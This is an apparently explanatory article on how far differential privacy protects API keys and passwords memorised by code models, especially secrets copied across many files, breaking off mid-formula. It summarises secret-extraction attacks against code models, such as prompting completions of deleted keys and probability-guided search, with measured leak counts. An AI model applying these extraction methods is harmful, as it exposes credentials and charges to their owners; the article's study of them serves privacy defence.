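# Differential privacy and memorised secrets in code models: what the per-example guarantee covers when a secret is copied across files

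## Secrets in source code and the definition of differential privacy

Code models are language models that write and complete source code. Companies train them on very large collections of public code, which contain passwords, keys and access tokens that programmers left there, usually by mistake. A model can memorise such a string and later output it to a stranger. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a training procedure limits how much any one piece of the training data can change the resulting model. This limit applies to each piece separately, though, and the same password or key can appear in many pieces.

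Suppose a developer writes a program that sends text messages through a paid service. The service issues an API key, which the program sends with every request to identify the account to bill. The key consists of 32 random hexadecimal characters, starting with 7c1e. The developer pastes it into a configuration file, config.yaml, and commits the file to a public GitHub repository. Several people fork the repository, which copies every file to their own accounts. One of them turns the messaging code into a small library and includes the configuration file. A blogger pastes the file into a tutorial about the library, and some readers paste it into their own projects. A year later, somebody gathers public code to train a model. The gathered data contains the key many times, with different text around it in different places.

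A secret is a string in code whose disclosure does harm, such as a password, private encryption key or access token. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that secrets leak through configuration files, test scripts, documentation, dependency files and logs as well as source code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, up 34% on the year before. GitGuardian sells tools for finding secrets, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers. Its finding that 64% of the valid secrets it found in 2022 still worked four years later may be more useful here, because it means that a key a model picked up from an old file can still be used to run up charges on the owner's account.

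Copying is an older problem and has been measured less well. Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019), in *How Bad Can It Git?*, scanned public GitHub files in 2017 and 2018 for keys with recognisable formats. Among secrets found in only one owner's repositories, the average secret appeared in 1.52 files and the most copied one in 5,502. About 6% of distinct secrets had spread to several owners, as the messaging key has. Many of those were harmless test keys, but when the researchers inspected a sample by hand, they judged two thirds of the multiple-owner Amazon keys to be sensitive, compared with 92% of the single-owner ones.

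### Keys, passwords and bits

The messaging key protects the account only because nobody can guess it. Entropy puts a number on that. For a string drawn at random from a set of possibilities x, each with probability p(x), Shannon's formula gives the entropy in bits:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A secret chosen from N equally likely possibilities has log₂ N bits of entropy. A hexadecimal character has 16 possible values, or 4 bits, so a random 32-character key has 128 bits. A single guess at the key succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹.

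Real tokens contain roughly this many random bits. GitHub's *Announcing npm's new access token format* explains that tokens for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, went from 128 bits to 178. In a post on the design of its own tokens, GitHub calculates that 30 random characters from an alphabet of 62 give 178 bits. The rest of the token adds no randomness, because it consists of a fixed prefix, such as ghp and an underscore, and a six-character checksum that anyone can compute from the other characters. A model that has seen thousands of tokens can therefore print the prefix and some plausible characters after it without having memorised any token, so only a match with a real token's random characters is evidence of memorisation.

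Bonneau (2012), in *The Science of Guessing*, estimated that passwords people make up provide fewer than 10 bits of security against an attacker who tries common guesses on many accounts online, and about 20 bits against the best possible offline dictionary attack. Ten bits is roughly one chance in a thousand. Bonneau avoided Shannon's formula because no sample of realistic size is enough to estimate it for passwords. *Strength of Passwords*, from the US standards institute NIST, also calls the entropy of user-chosen passwords hard to estimate. When a website requires a capital, a digit and a symbol, people still tend to choose predictable passwords such as "Password1!".

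If a code model fills in a password field with "Password1!", that is weak evidence of a leak, because it would probably have done so whichever files were in its training data. But a model that fills in the API key field with all 32 characters of the messaging key is very unlikely to have done so by chance.

### How a model comes to hold a string

A language model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text, and assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones before. Training changes the model's parameters, written θ, so that the tokens that really came next get higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, write it as

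L(θ) = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where the y's are the tokens the model has to predict and x is any input that it can read but does not have to predict. When a company trains a model on raw code there is usually no x, and every token in the file counts towards the loss.

If each hexadecimal character is one token, a model that has never seen the messaging key can do no better than give each character a probability of 1/16, for a total loss of 128 bits (using base-2 logarithms). The model can reduce this loss only by learning to associate the key with its context, the field name and the surrounding lines, because no rule of programming predicts the characters. Each time the key appears in training, the update strengthens this association a little. Once every character has a probability of 0.9, random sampling from the model produces the whole key about 3% of the time. At 0.99, the figure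 is 72%. An attacker who uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, gets the key every time once the correct character ranks first at each position.

Whether a model can recall a secret depends partly on whether it had to predict that secret during training. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned models on emails containing planted four-digit codes. When the input already showed the code, the models learned to copy it and could not recall it once it was removed, even after a great deal of repetition. Recall could become reliable when the input hid the code and the models had to predict it from the surrounding text. A key in a configuration file is like the hidden codes, at least at its first appearance, because nothing earlier in the file reveals it.

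The number of repetitions needed for memorisation varies. In one of the team's experiments, greedy decoding recovered many codes that appeared four times, but other planted codes in the same runs appeared up to 64 times. Codes that appeared twice left a clear trace in those mixed runs, but none when every planted code appeared twice. A four-digit code is also only about 13 bits, a tenth of what the messaging key would require. For training from scratch on large collections, *Position* (2026) summarises several lines of work as showing that verbatim memorisation takes substantial repetition. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) surveys earlier results and reports that larger models and longer prompts also raise the rate. In code models, *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (Catal, Rani and Gall, 2025) found the most memorisation for snippets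 that were frequent and had low entropy. A random key in a single file is rare and has high entropy, but copying it across files makes it frequent.

Memorisation does harm when somebody extracts the memorised string, which means obtaining it from the model by querying the model or inspecting its weights. Catal and colleagues cite earlier work that extracted API keys and email addresses from code models. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) gives a usable test for extraction. The attacker can query the model and knows the text that precedes the secret, but not the secret, and succeeds if the secret appears in the output.

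In membership inference, a different attack, the attacker already has a candidate string and tests whether it was in the training data, typically by checking whether the model gives it a suspiciously low loss. This is of little use by itself against the messaging key, because an attacker who already had the key would not need the model, and nobody can test all 2¹²⁸ candidates. It is more useful for filtering, where an attacker has the model generate a large amount of text and uses membership scores to pick out the parts most likely to come from the training data. But a model may respond measurably differently to a training string than to unseen ones and still never output it, which is why Noor and colleagues measure loss gaps and extraction separately.

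### The definition

Differential privacy approaches the problem from the side of the training procedure. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, state the definition in the form that most work on language models uses. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

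Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the whole training run, from the data to the finished weights. It has to involve chance because the definition compares probabilities. D and D′ are neighbouring datasets, identical except that one contains a single extra item. S can be any set of finished models, for instance all the models that complete the API key field in config.yaml with the 32 characters of the messaging key.

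The parameter ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities through the factor e^ε, which is about 7.4 at ε = 2. If an outcome has a 1 in 1,000 chance when the extra item is absent, its chance when the item is present is at most 7.4 in 1,000, plus δ. Catal and colleagues trained code models at ε = 0.1, 1 and 10, which correspond to factors of about 1.1, 2.7 and 22,000.

The guarantee also limits outcomes that are already likely. Suppose an outcome has probability 50% without the item. Multiplying this by 7.4 gives more than 1, which sets no useful limit. But the inequality holds for every S and in both directions, so it also applies to the opposite outcome. That outcome also has probability 50% without the item, so its probability with the item must be at least 0.5/7.4, or about 7%. The original outcome can therefore rise from 50% to at most about 93% (leaving δ aside).

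The parameter δ is an additive allowance, and it needs to be tiny. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ, and did nothing else, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With a million records and δ at one in a million, it would publish one record on average. Abadi and colleagues therefore prefer δ to be smaller than one divided by the size of the dataset. Catal and colleagues set it exactly at that limit.

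The differential privacy inequality compares two training runs, one with an item and one without, and it treats a file containing a live key exactly like a file of sorting functions. Much of its appeal is that nobody has to find the secrets beforehand or agree on what counts as one. Abadi and colleagues allow for a very well-informed attacker, who knows the training method, has the finished parameters and even controls all the rest of the training data. The trade-off for this generality is that the guarantee covers only the effect of an item's presence and does not rule out the model printing a particular string.

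If S is the set of models from which a given attack extracts the messaging key, the inequality limits the attack's chance of success to e^ε times what it would have been without the item, plus δ. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) argues that differentially private training bounds membership inference and related attacks but "does not constrain extractability risk". That is too broad as a general statement, but it does hold for strings that the attack would have obtained anyway. A model can give high probability to a standard licence text, or to "Password1!", at any value of ε, because adding or removing one file makes no difference to it. How much the limit protects a secret therefore depends on the attack's chance of success without the item.

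### One step of DP-SGD

Nearly all differentially private training of language models uses DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent repeatedly takes a batch of training examples, computes which direction to move the parameters to lower the loss on that batch, and moves them a small distance that way. In language models, a training example is often a window, which is a stretch of text with a fixed number of tokens. One such window contains the developer's config.yaml.

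At each step, DP-SGD draws a random batch by including each example independently with probability q, the sampling rate. The window containing the key is therefore in some batches but not in most. DP-SGD then computes a separate gradient for each example, whereas ordinary training needs only the gradient for the whole batch. Each gradient is a vector with one number per parameter, and its length (norm) measures how strongly the example would change the model.

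Then the algorithm clips. If an example's gradient is longer than a chosen limit C, the algorithm shrinks it to length C, and otherwise leaves it alone. With C = 1, a gradient of length 8 shrinks to an eighth and one of length 0.4 stays as it is. A window with 128 bits of unpredictable text in it may well pull hard, and after clipping it pulls no harder than any other window is allowed to. The algorithm adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise to the sum, an independent random number for each parameter with standard deviation σC. Here σ is the noise multiplier. Finally it moves the parameters. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, puts the step into one line, which in the present symbols is

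θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ( Σ clip(gᵢ) + ξ ), with clip(g) = g / max(1, ‖g‖/C) and ξ drawn from N(0, σ²C²I)

where gᵢ is the gradient of example i, the sum runs over the batch, and η is the learning rate. Without the noise, clipping alone would still reduce the influence of the window, but it would prove nothing, since an attacker who knew everything else could subtract it and see what was left.

VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD, gives an idea of how well such an attacker could detect the window despite the noise. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) reports a noise multiplier of 0.614, an expected batch of 517,989 windows and 100,000 steps. In a step that includes the window, its clipped gradient shifts the sum by at most C, which is 1.6 standard deviations of the noise. That would be a fairly good hint if the attacker knew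 which steps included the window, but random sampling hides this. If the 13 trillion tokens of training data make about 12.7 billion windows of 1,024 tokens, then q, the probability that a given window enters a given batch, is around 1 in 24,500, and the window enters about four of the 100,000 batches.

Each training step can reveal a little about the training data, and these small leaks add up. A privacy accountant is a calculation that bounds the total. It takes q, σ, the number of steps and a chosen δ, and returns an ε for the whole training run. It works with the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probabilities under D and under D′. Abadi and colleagues found a way to bound this loss more tightly than earlier theorems did. For a run with q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, their accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26, where the best earlier theorem gave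 9.34 for the same run. A reported ε is therefore a proven upper limit, and a better proof can lower it without any change to the model.

### The privacy unit

Neighbouring datasets differ in a single item, called the privacy unit, and whoever trains the model has to decide what that unit is. Abadi and colleagues, who classified images, used one image with its label, and Catal and colleagues used the code snippet. For VaultGemma, it was a window of 1,024 tokens, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The unit could also be a file, a repository, or everything one person has written. The same ε means something quite different for each unit. O'Reilly's *Eyes on the Privacy Unit*, a chapter from a textbook on differential privacy, warns that units in real deployments may not correspond to individuals, which obscures what the guarantee means.

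The units need not correspond to secrets either. Let D be the collection of public code that contains the messaging key, and let the unit be a window. D′ is then the same collection without the window that holds the developer's config.yaml. The key is still in D′, because the forks, the library and the tutorial all contain it. A model trained on D′ might readily print the key, and the guarantee would allow a model trained on D to do the same. Sinha and colleagues state that if their sampling repeated a sequence, each repeat counts as a separate unit. Group privacy gives some weaker protection to several units taken together, such as the windows that contain this key.

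## Measured leakage from code models trained without differential privacy

The more often code models leak secrets, the more a weaker guarantee for copied secrets matters. As far as their makers have disclosed, the models in this section were trained without differential privacy. Researchers have mostly tested such models by deleting a key from a file, having the model fill the gap, and checking what it writes.

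### Real keys and plausible fakes

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, tested six code completion tools, including GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. They picked 18 kinds of credential with recognisable formats and collected 50 GitHub files containing each kind. They removed the credential from each of the 900 files, along with any others they could detect, so the tools saw only the surrounding code. The experiments ran in 2023 and early 2024, so the tools are now old.

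The tools returned blanks, variable names, placeholders and many strings that looked like keys. The team called a string plausible if it had the right format, enough variety in its characters, no obvious pattern (such as four identical characters in a row) and no ordinary words such as "example". They then searched GitHub for each plausible string and took a match as proof of memorisation, because an invented random key has practically no chance of matching a published one.

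| Tool | Suggestions | Plausible keys | Matches on GitHub | Matches that were the deleted key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 8,127 | 2,702 | 200 | 103 |
| CodeWhisperer | 736 | 129 | 18 | 11 |
| Code Llama | 194 | 100 | 24 | 11 |
| Stable Code | 70 | 52 | 11 | 2 |
| Gemini | 551 | 445 | 8 | 3 |
| ChatGPT | 353 | 96 | 4 | 3 |

Copilot's numbers are larger partly because it offered up to ten suggestions for each gap. Counting its plausible keys as leaks would overstate the confirmed number by a factor of 13. Gemini was the best of the six at producing plausible keys, but nearly all of them matched nothing, so its factor would be over 50.

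The GitHub search can also undercount leaked keys, because it finds only those that are still public, which an attacker could read on GitHub without any model. If an owner deleted a key from GitHub after the model's training, a leak of that key would do more harm, but this method would count the key as fake. Huang and colleagues therefore describe their figures as a lower bound.

Not every match is a secret either. For ethical reasons, the team tried only three kinds of key, all for testing payment services in a sandbox where no real money moves. Two keys worked, but both were examples printed in the official documentation of Stripe, a payments company, and most of the six tools produced them. The study confirmed hundreds of memorised strings. It found no working key that could have hurt anyone, but it did not try the kinds of key that could.

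About half of Copilot's matches were keys other than the one deleted from the file. Copilot had learned them elsewhere and produced them in a new context. An attacker may therefore be able to extract a copied secret without reconstructing any of the files that contained it. Copilot's optional filter against suggestions that match public code roughly halved the number of plausible keys, but Copilot still suggested some memorised ones.

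### What token probabilities reveal

Anyone with a model's weights can see the probability it gave each token. Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, used these probabilities to compare real keys with ones the model had made up. They prompted StarCoder2-15B, an open code model, to complete several kinds of key, then checked whether each key was real by trying it on the relevant service or searching for it on GitHub. This gave them 311 real keys and 311 fakes.

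For real Google keys, the model's confidence was typically low for the first few tokens and then very high, presumably because several memorised keys fit the context at the start and only one did after a few characters. By the tenth token, the probabilities were above 0.9 for the 100 real keys, but anywhere between 0 and 0.9 for many of the fakes. The model also tended to generate real keys in tokens of several characters and fakes one character at a time, often with repetition.

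An attack that always takes the most likely first token will therefore miss keys that the model could have finished. Nie and colleagues built a search that used these differences and ran it on five open models, giving each model 1,200 gaps to fill. It recovered 1,076 real keys in total, counting a key once for each model that produced it. On the same models, an ordinary search that keeps the five best candidates at each step recovered 845, and Huang and colleagues' procedure recovered 230. Each model's memorised keys were the same under all three methods, so a failed extraction is weak evidence that a model does not hold a secret. Schwarzschild and colleagues give the same warning about their own tests with planted codes.

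A model's high confidence in a string shows that it has memorised the string, but the string may be harmless. Nie and colleagues used their score to label tokens as belonging to real or fake keys. In StarCoder2, 90% of the tokens labelled real did belong to real keys, but in DeepSeek-Coder only 47% did, because that model had memorised a sample key from documentation and the score mislabelled it as real. Even among the real keys recovered, the most common were Stripe test keys, which belong to Stripe's sandbox.

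### Newer models

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, report extracting keys from three newer systems using only the text the models returned. GPT-Codex 5.3 produced one key for the AI company DeepSeek's service, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced two DeepSeek keys, and Qwen3-27B produced two DeepSeek keys and a Google key. All six had public matches on GitHub, and the team did not test whether they still worked. The keys show that this kind of leakage did not end with the tools of 2023, but they don't measure how often it happens.

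The same team also measured how often models reveal planted keys. They fine-tuned three open models on sets of 100 code snippets, each snippet containing a different valid key, and then asked for the keys. Plain querying recovered an average of 28, 30 and 44 of every 100 keys from the three models. Recovery varied widely between services, from 3 keys in 100 to 59. Each key appeared in only one snippet, so one copy can be enough for a model to reveal a key when it trains on little else. A single snippet has far less influence when it is among the billions used to train a model from scratch.

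For larger commercial models, too, only a small share of plausible leaks are confirmed. In *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 6,000 requests to each of five GPT and DeepSeek models for code involving personal data or credentials. The GPT models produced an average of 1,489 plausible values each. About 302 of these had a suitable match on GitHub, and two of the researchers read the matching files and confirmed 106. The DeepSeek models averaged 80 confirmed leaks. Most of the confirmed leaks were personal details such as names and email addresses. The average GPT model had eight confirmed leaks of secret keys and the average DeepSeek model had six, from 400 requests each.

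A GitHub match is strong evidence of memorisation for a random key but weaker evidence for a password, since a model can produce a common password without having memorised anyone's file. Ge and colleagues also excluded any string with more than 100 matches, reasoning that such widespread strings are less likely to be real information. This filter is reasonable for names like John Doe, but it would also remove the most heavily copied keys.

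When the training data is public, researchers can look for secrets there first instead of in a model's output. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scrub It Out!*, ran a secret scanner over 5.3 million Python training samples and flagged about 18% of them, including samples flagged for email and IP addresses. They then gave two small models the true text up to each point in a flagged string and recorded how often each model's top prediction for the next token was correct. About 7% of all the training samples scored above a threshold, and the researchers describe these as memorised.

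That figure is the share that passed a threshold, not the share an attacker could extract. The threshold was the average score on code the models had never seen, 46% of tokens for one model and 49% for the other. An email address can pass because its ending is predictable. If a model got half the characters of the messaging key right, even an attacker who knew which ones were right would still have to guess 64 bits.

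### Functional memorisation

All these tests look for particular strings. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) looked for functional memorisation, in which a model rewrites learned code in a different form. They count a function as functionally memorised if the model's version behaves like the original on the same inputs but has different text, and a similar model that has not trained on the function fails to produce an equivalent.

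The team took up to 5,000 functions per dataset from the training data of four open models, choosing only functions with some logic worth protecting. They gave each model a function's opening line and some of the code before it, and the model wrote the rest. A coding agent then made up about ten inputs, ran the original and the model's version on them, and compared everything the two returned or changed. The team counted the versions as equivalent if they agreed on 80% of the inputs. One original function contained fixed values for certain cities, and OLMo-3-32B reproduced the same logic in restructured code that a text comparison did not flag.

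Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions, depending on the model and programming language. The models reproduced another 0.3–1.0% nearly word for word where the reference model did not. The comparison is needed because a model can match a function without having trained on it. For functions in C, the reference version of OLMo-3-32B matched the original's behaviour 6.3% of the time. Comparing the two models approximates the definition of differential privacy, which compares two datasets, one with the item and one without. The reference models were earlier checkpoints that had also missed a great deal of other training data, so some of the apparent memorisation may just be the later model's greater skill.

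An API key stops working if a single character changes, so functional memorisation is mainly a problem for proprietary logic. However, some programs assemble a key from fragments or decode it from another form. A model that faithfully rewrote such a program would reveal the key without printing it as one string, and a search of the output for known keys would miss it.

### What happens as copies increase

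Researchers had linked duplication to memorisation in ordinary text before anyone measured it in code. According to Zhao and colleagues, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel showed in 2022 that models regenerate repeated sequences disproportionately often. Huang and colleagues cite a study from the same year in which Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation increases with duplication, model size and prompt length. In that study, the model GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of its training data.

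In an early result for code, Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, extracted 47% of their test passages from CodeGen-Mono-16B. This rate depends heavily on the choice of samples, because they selected passages that were easy to extract. They drew the passages from files with at least five duplicates on GitHub, and kept only those that a smaller model of the same family could already complete from a longer prompt.

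Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, come closer to a curve of leakage against number of copies. They fine-tuned StarCoder2 models on 20,000 Java files for three passes and grouped 300-token passages by how many times each appeared in those files. For 1,000 passages from each group, they gave the model 100 tokens of the passage and counted how often it reproduced the next 50 exactly. They also ran the test on the models before fine-tuning. The table gives results for the smallest and largest models, with 3 and 15 billion parameters.

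| Copies in the fine-tuning files | 3B, before | 3B, after | 15B, before | 15B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 4.9% | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 23.7% | 7.5% | 35.2% |
| 3 | 12.2% | 45.1% | 12.7% | 54.4% |
| More than 3 | 26.3% | 63.1% | 30.0% | 60.9% |

In the smaller model, fine-tuning added 2.5 percentage points for passages with one copy, 17 for those with two and 33 for those with three.

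However, the "before" columns rise too, and the copies in the fine-tuning files cannot have caused that. Text that people copy a lot tends to be standard text, which a model can often predict without having seen the file. The untuned smaller model completed 120 of the passages with three copies, and 107 of those 120 were software licences. Subtracting the "before" rate removes the passages that the model could already complete, but predictable text may also be easier to memorise, and subtraction does not correct for that. Catal and colleagues found that the most memorised snippets were both frequent and low in entropy, which also leaves unclear how much of the memorisation was due to copying.

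A random key is among the least predictable text, so its curve could well be lower than this one. However, Salerno and colleagues recovered 46% of the three-copy passages containing dictionaries and other stored data from the fine-tuned 3B model, compared with 25% of those containing program logic. A configuration file is more like stored data than program logic.

An experimenter has to control how many copies each string gets to separate the effect of copying from that of predictability. Schwarzschild and colleagues did this with their planted codes, and recovery still rose with repetition. They claim only this trend and say their recovery rates do not carry over to real private records.

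Duplicates are also unevenly spread. Meeus and colleagues counted near-duplicates of each function they tested in the Python part of OLMo-3's late training data. Functions that the 32B model reproduced almost word for word had 4.8 textual near-duplicates on average, against 0.2 for those it reproduced in neither text nor behaviour. Functions it reproduced only in behaviour differed from those it did not reproduce in how much code did a similar job in different words, with 83 such relatives on average against 14. The data was curated, and raw public code may well contain more repetition.

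Secrets seem to be copied unevenly in the same way. Meli and colleagues found that single-owner secrets appeared in under two files on average, but that the most copied one appeared in thousands. Most secrets would therefore belong near the top of the Java table, and a few would fall far beyond its last row.

However, the table counts copies of whole passages. Salerno and colleagues even excluded any passage whose last 50 tokens also appeared after a different beginning. The messaging key appears in a configuration file, a library and a blogger's tutorial, with different text around it in each, so a count of repeated 300-token passages could treat all three passages as unique.

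## What the guarantee proves about a secret in a single training example

Suppose nobody forked the developer's repository or copied config.yaml, so the messaging key appears in only one window of the training data. Differential privacy handles this case best. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) argues that the guarantee fits most private text badly, because people repeat and discuss private matters in many places, but that a password inside a single record may be an exception.

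### A limit on the chance of extraction

Let D be the training data with the window that holds the key, and D′ the same data without it. An attack is any procedure that takes the finished model and outputs a string. Let S be the event that the attacker outputs the messaging key. The differential privacy inequality then becomes

Pr[attacker outputs the key, training on D] ≤ e^ε · p + δ

where p is the baseline probability, the chance that the same attack outputs the key when the company trains on D′.

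The messaging service drew the key at random from 2¹²⁸ possibilities, and a model trained on D′ contains no information about it. Any string the attack outputs therefore matches the key with probability p = 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. This probability is over both the service's random draw and the randomness in training. If the key were treated as fixed, p would mean little, because for any given key there is an attack that always outputs it, even though that attack works against only one key in 2¹²⁸.

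The table uses the parameters of VaultGemma, ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, for which e^ε is about 7.4.

| Secret, in one window only | Baseline p | e^ε · p | Limit on extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password that the attack guesses one time in 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Random six-digit code | 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Random ten-digit number | 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
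| Random 128-bit key | 3 × 10⁻³⁹ | 2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

An attacker who had a one in 10,000 chance of guessing the password before training has at most about a one in 1,350 chance afterwards. For the key, the first term is so small that the limit is effectively δ, about one in 9 billion.

### The role of δ

With these parameters, δ is larger than e^ε · p for any secret with more than about 36 random bits. A 64-bit token, the messaging key and a 256-bit private key therefore all have the same proven limit, roughly the chance of guessing 33 random bits. Lowering ε would not reduce that limit. If the VaultGemma team had used δ = 10⁻⁵, a value common in experiments on small datasets, the limit for all three would have been one in 100,000.

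The difference matters more when there are many keys. Suppose the training data contains a million random keys, each in only one window. Expected values add up even when the events are not independent, so the expected number of keys that an attacker extracts is at most 1,000,000 × 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 0.00011. The chance that at least one key leaks is therefore at most about one in 9,000. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the same calculation would only limit the expected number of leaked keys to about ten.

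If VaultGemma's data makes about 12.7 billion windows, its δ of about one in 9 billion is about 1.4 times the usual limit of one divided by the number of training examples. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, writing that δ should be "cryptographically small". A δ of one in 9 billion is reassuring for a single key, but key designers would not accept it as a security level.

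With DP-SGD's Gaussian noise, the privacy loss occasionally exceeds ε, but usually not by much. DP-SGD does not publish a window once in 9 billion runs, although the definition would permit that. One training run also satisfies many (ε, δ) pairs at once, with a larger ε for a smaller δ. A company that reports only one pair has probably chosen a poor one for a long random key.

### Prompts, weights and repeated queries

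The inequality holds for every attack, so the attacker may use any prompt, including the exact lines that come before the key in config.yaml, or download the weights and study them. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) adds that the guarantee holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and other datasets. For DP-SGD, it also covers an attacker who saw the noisy gradient from every training step. The standard proof assumes this level of access, as Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle explain in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023), and the finished model contains no more information than those gradients.

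The guarantee also covers anything the company later does with the model, as long as it does not use the window again. This property is called post-processing. *Differential Privacy* (2014), which proposes an economic method for choosing ε, states that if M is differentially private and f is any function of its output, then f applied to that output is also differentially private. The company can compress the model, fine-tune it on other code, or train a second model on its output, and the same ε and δ still apply to the window. But if a coding assistant can search the original repository while it answers, it can read the key from the file, and the guarantee for the weights does not prevent this.

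Asking the model many times raises p but does not change ε. If an attacker collects N outputs and succeeds when any of them contains the key, p is at most N times 2⁻¹²⁸. The attacker would need about 5 × 10²⁷ outputs before e^ε · p was as large as δ. For the password, a hundred different guesses could raise p from one in 10,000 to one in 100, and the limit to 7.4%. Repeated attempts do help in practice. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, reports that taking five tries instead of one raised exact extraction from VaultGemma from 7.6% to 9.8%. That result is for frequently repeated text, which the single-copy limit does not cover.

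The attacker also has to check each guess. *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks with Rényi Differential Privacy* (Stock, Shilov and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a phone number, which the attacker has to dial to exploit. If a service locks an account after a few failed logins, the attacker can test only a few guesses, whatever the model outputs.

Outside knowledge works in the same way. Suppose the developer once posted a screenshot that showed the first 24 of the key's 32 characters. The missing eight characters have 32 bits of entropy, so p rises to about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the limit to 1.8 × 10⁻⁹. Most of the increase in the attacker's chance of guessing the key comes from the screenshot, because training can multiply that chance by at most about eight here.

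### Guessable strings, key formats and earlier training

The guarantee does not protect anything the model can learn from the rest of the data, which includes the format of GitHub tokens as well as common passwords. Thousands of windows contain tokens with the same prefix and length, so removing one window leaves the format just as easy to learn. A differentially private code model may therefore fill a gap with a convincing fake token without violating the guarantee.

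Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* explains the guarantee informally by saying that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but it can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. This description is fair for a random key but too generous for a fact with only two possible values, such as whether a test account is enabled. Kulynych and colleagues cite the formula (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1) for the highest accuracy an attacker can reach on a question with two equally likely answers, which comes to 88% at ε = 2.

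The guarantee also covers only the training stages that used differential privacy. Many teams start from a model that someone else trained without it and use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning. Suppose the original model already outputs the messaging key 72% of the time when given the right prompt, and a company then fine-tunes it on internal code with ε = 2. The neighbouring datasets differ in one window of internal code, and the key comes from neither of them, so the model outputs it with roughly the same high probability whichever dataset the company uses. This is consistent with the guarantee. Fine-tuning might make the model less likely to output the key, but no theorem ensures this.

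*VaultGemma* gives this as the main reason for training from scratch with differential privacy, and warns that calling a privately fine-tuned model "private" can create "a false sense of security". The danger is greatest with open weights, because anyone can search them for data memorised during the original training. If private training comes first and ordinary fine-tuning follows, the guarantee for the original data still holds, because the fine-tuning is post-processing, but the fine-tuning data has no protection.

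Even VaultGemma has a small gap of this kind. Google built its tokenizer, which earlier Gemma models also use, without differential privacy, and the proof treats the tokenizer as fixed. Tokenizers build their vocabulary from frequent pieces of text, so a key that appeared once is very unlikely to have affected it.

### Large ε and long secrets

Many researchers consider ε = 10 a weak guarantee, and it is weak against membership inference. Under the formula for two equally likely answers, an attacker could be right more than 99.99% of the time about whether a given window was in the training data. Extracting the messaging key is much harder because the attacker must get 128 bits right instead of one. Leaving δ aside, ε = 10 can multiply the chance of guessing the key by at most about 22,000, or roughly 2¹⁴, so that chance stays below 10⁻³⁴.

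For secrets in code, this is usually the more relevant comparison. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) considers a trading company that trains a code completion model on its own code. It does no harm for employees to know that a library for a secret investment exists, as long as they cannot see its contents. The paper therefore defines protection by two numbers for each secret: the attacker's highest chance of picking the right version before seeing the model, and the highest chance the company will accept afterwards.

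Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, gave this line of work its main theorem. Their attacker knows the whole training set except for one example, Z, and has a prior, which is a probability distribution over what Z might be. Let κ be the attacker's best chance of guessing Z closely enough without the model. What counts as close enough is a choice for whoever applies the theorem. With a photograph of a car, it could mean getting the number plate right and ignoring the background. If training satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, then for every attack

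Pr[success] ≤ κ · e^ε

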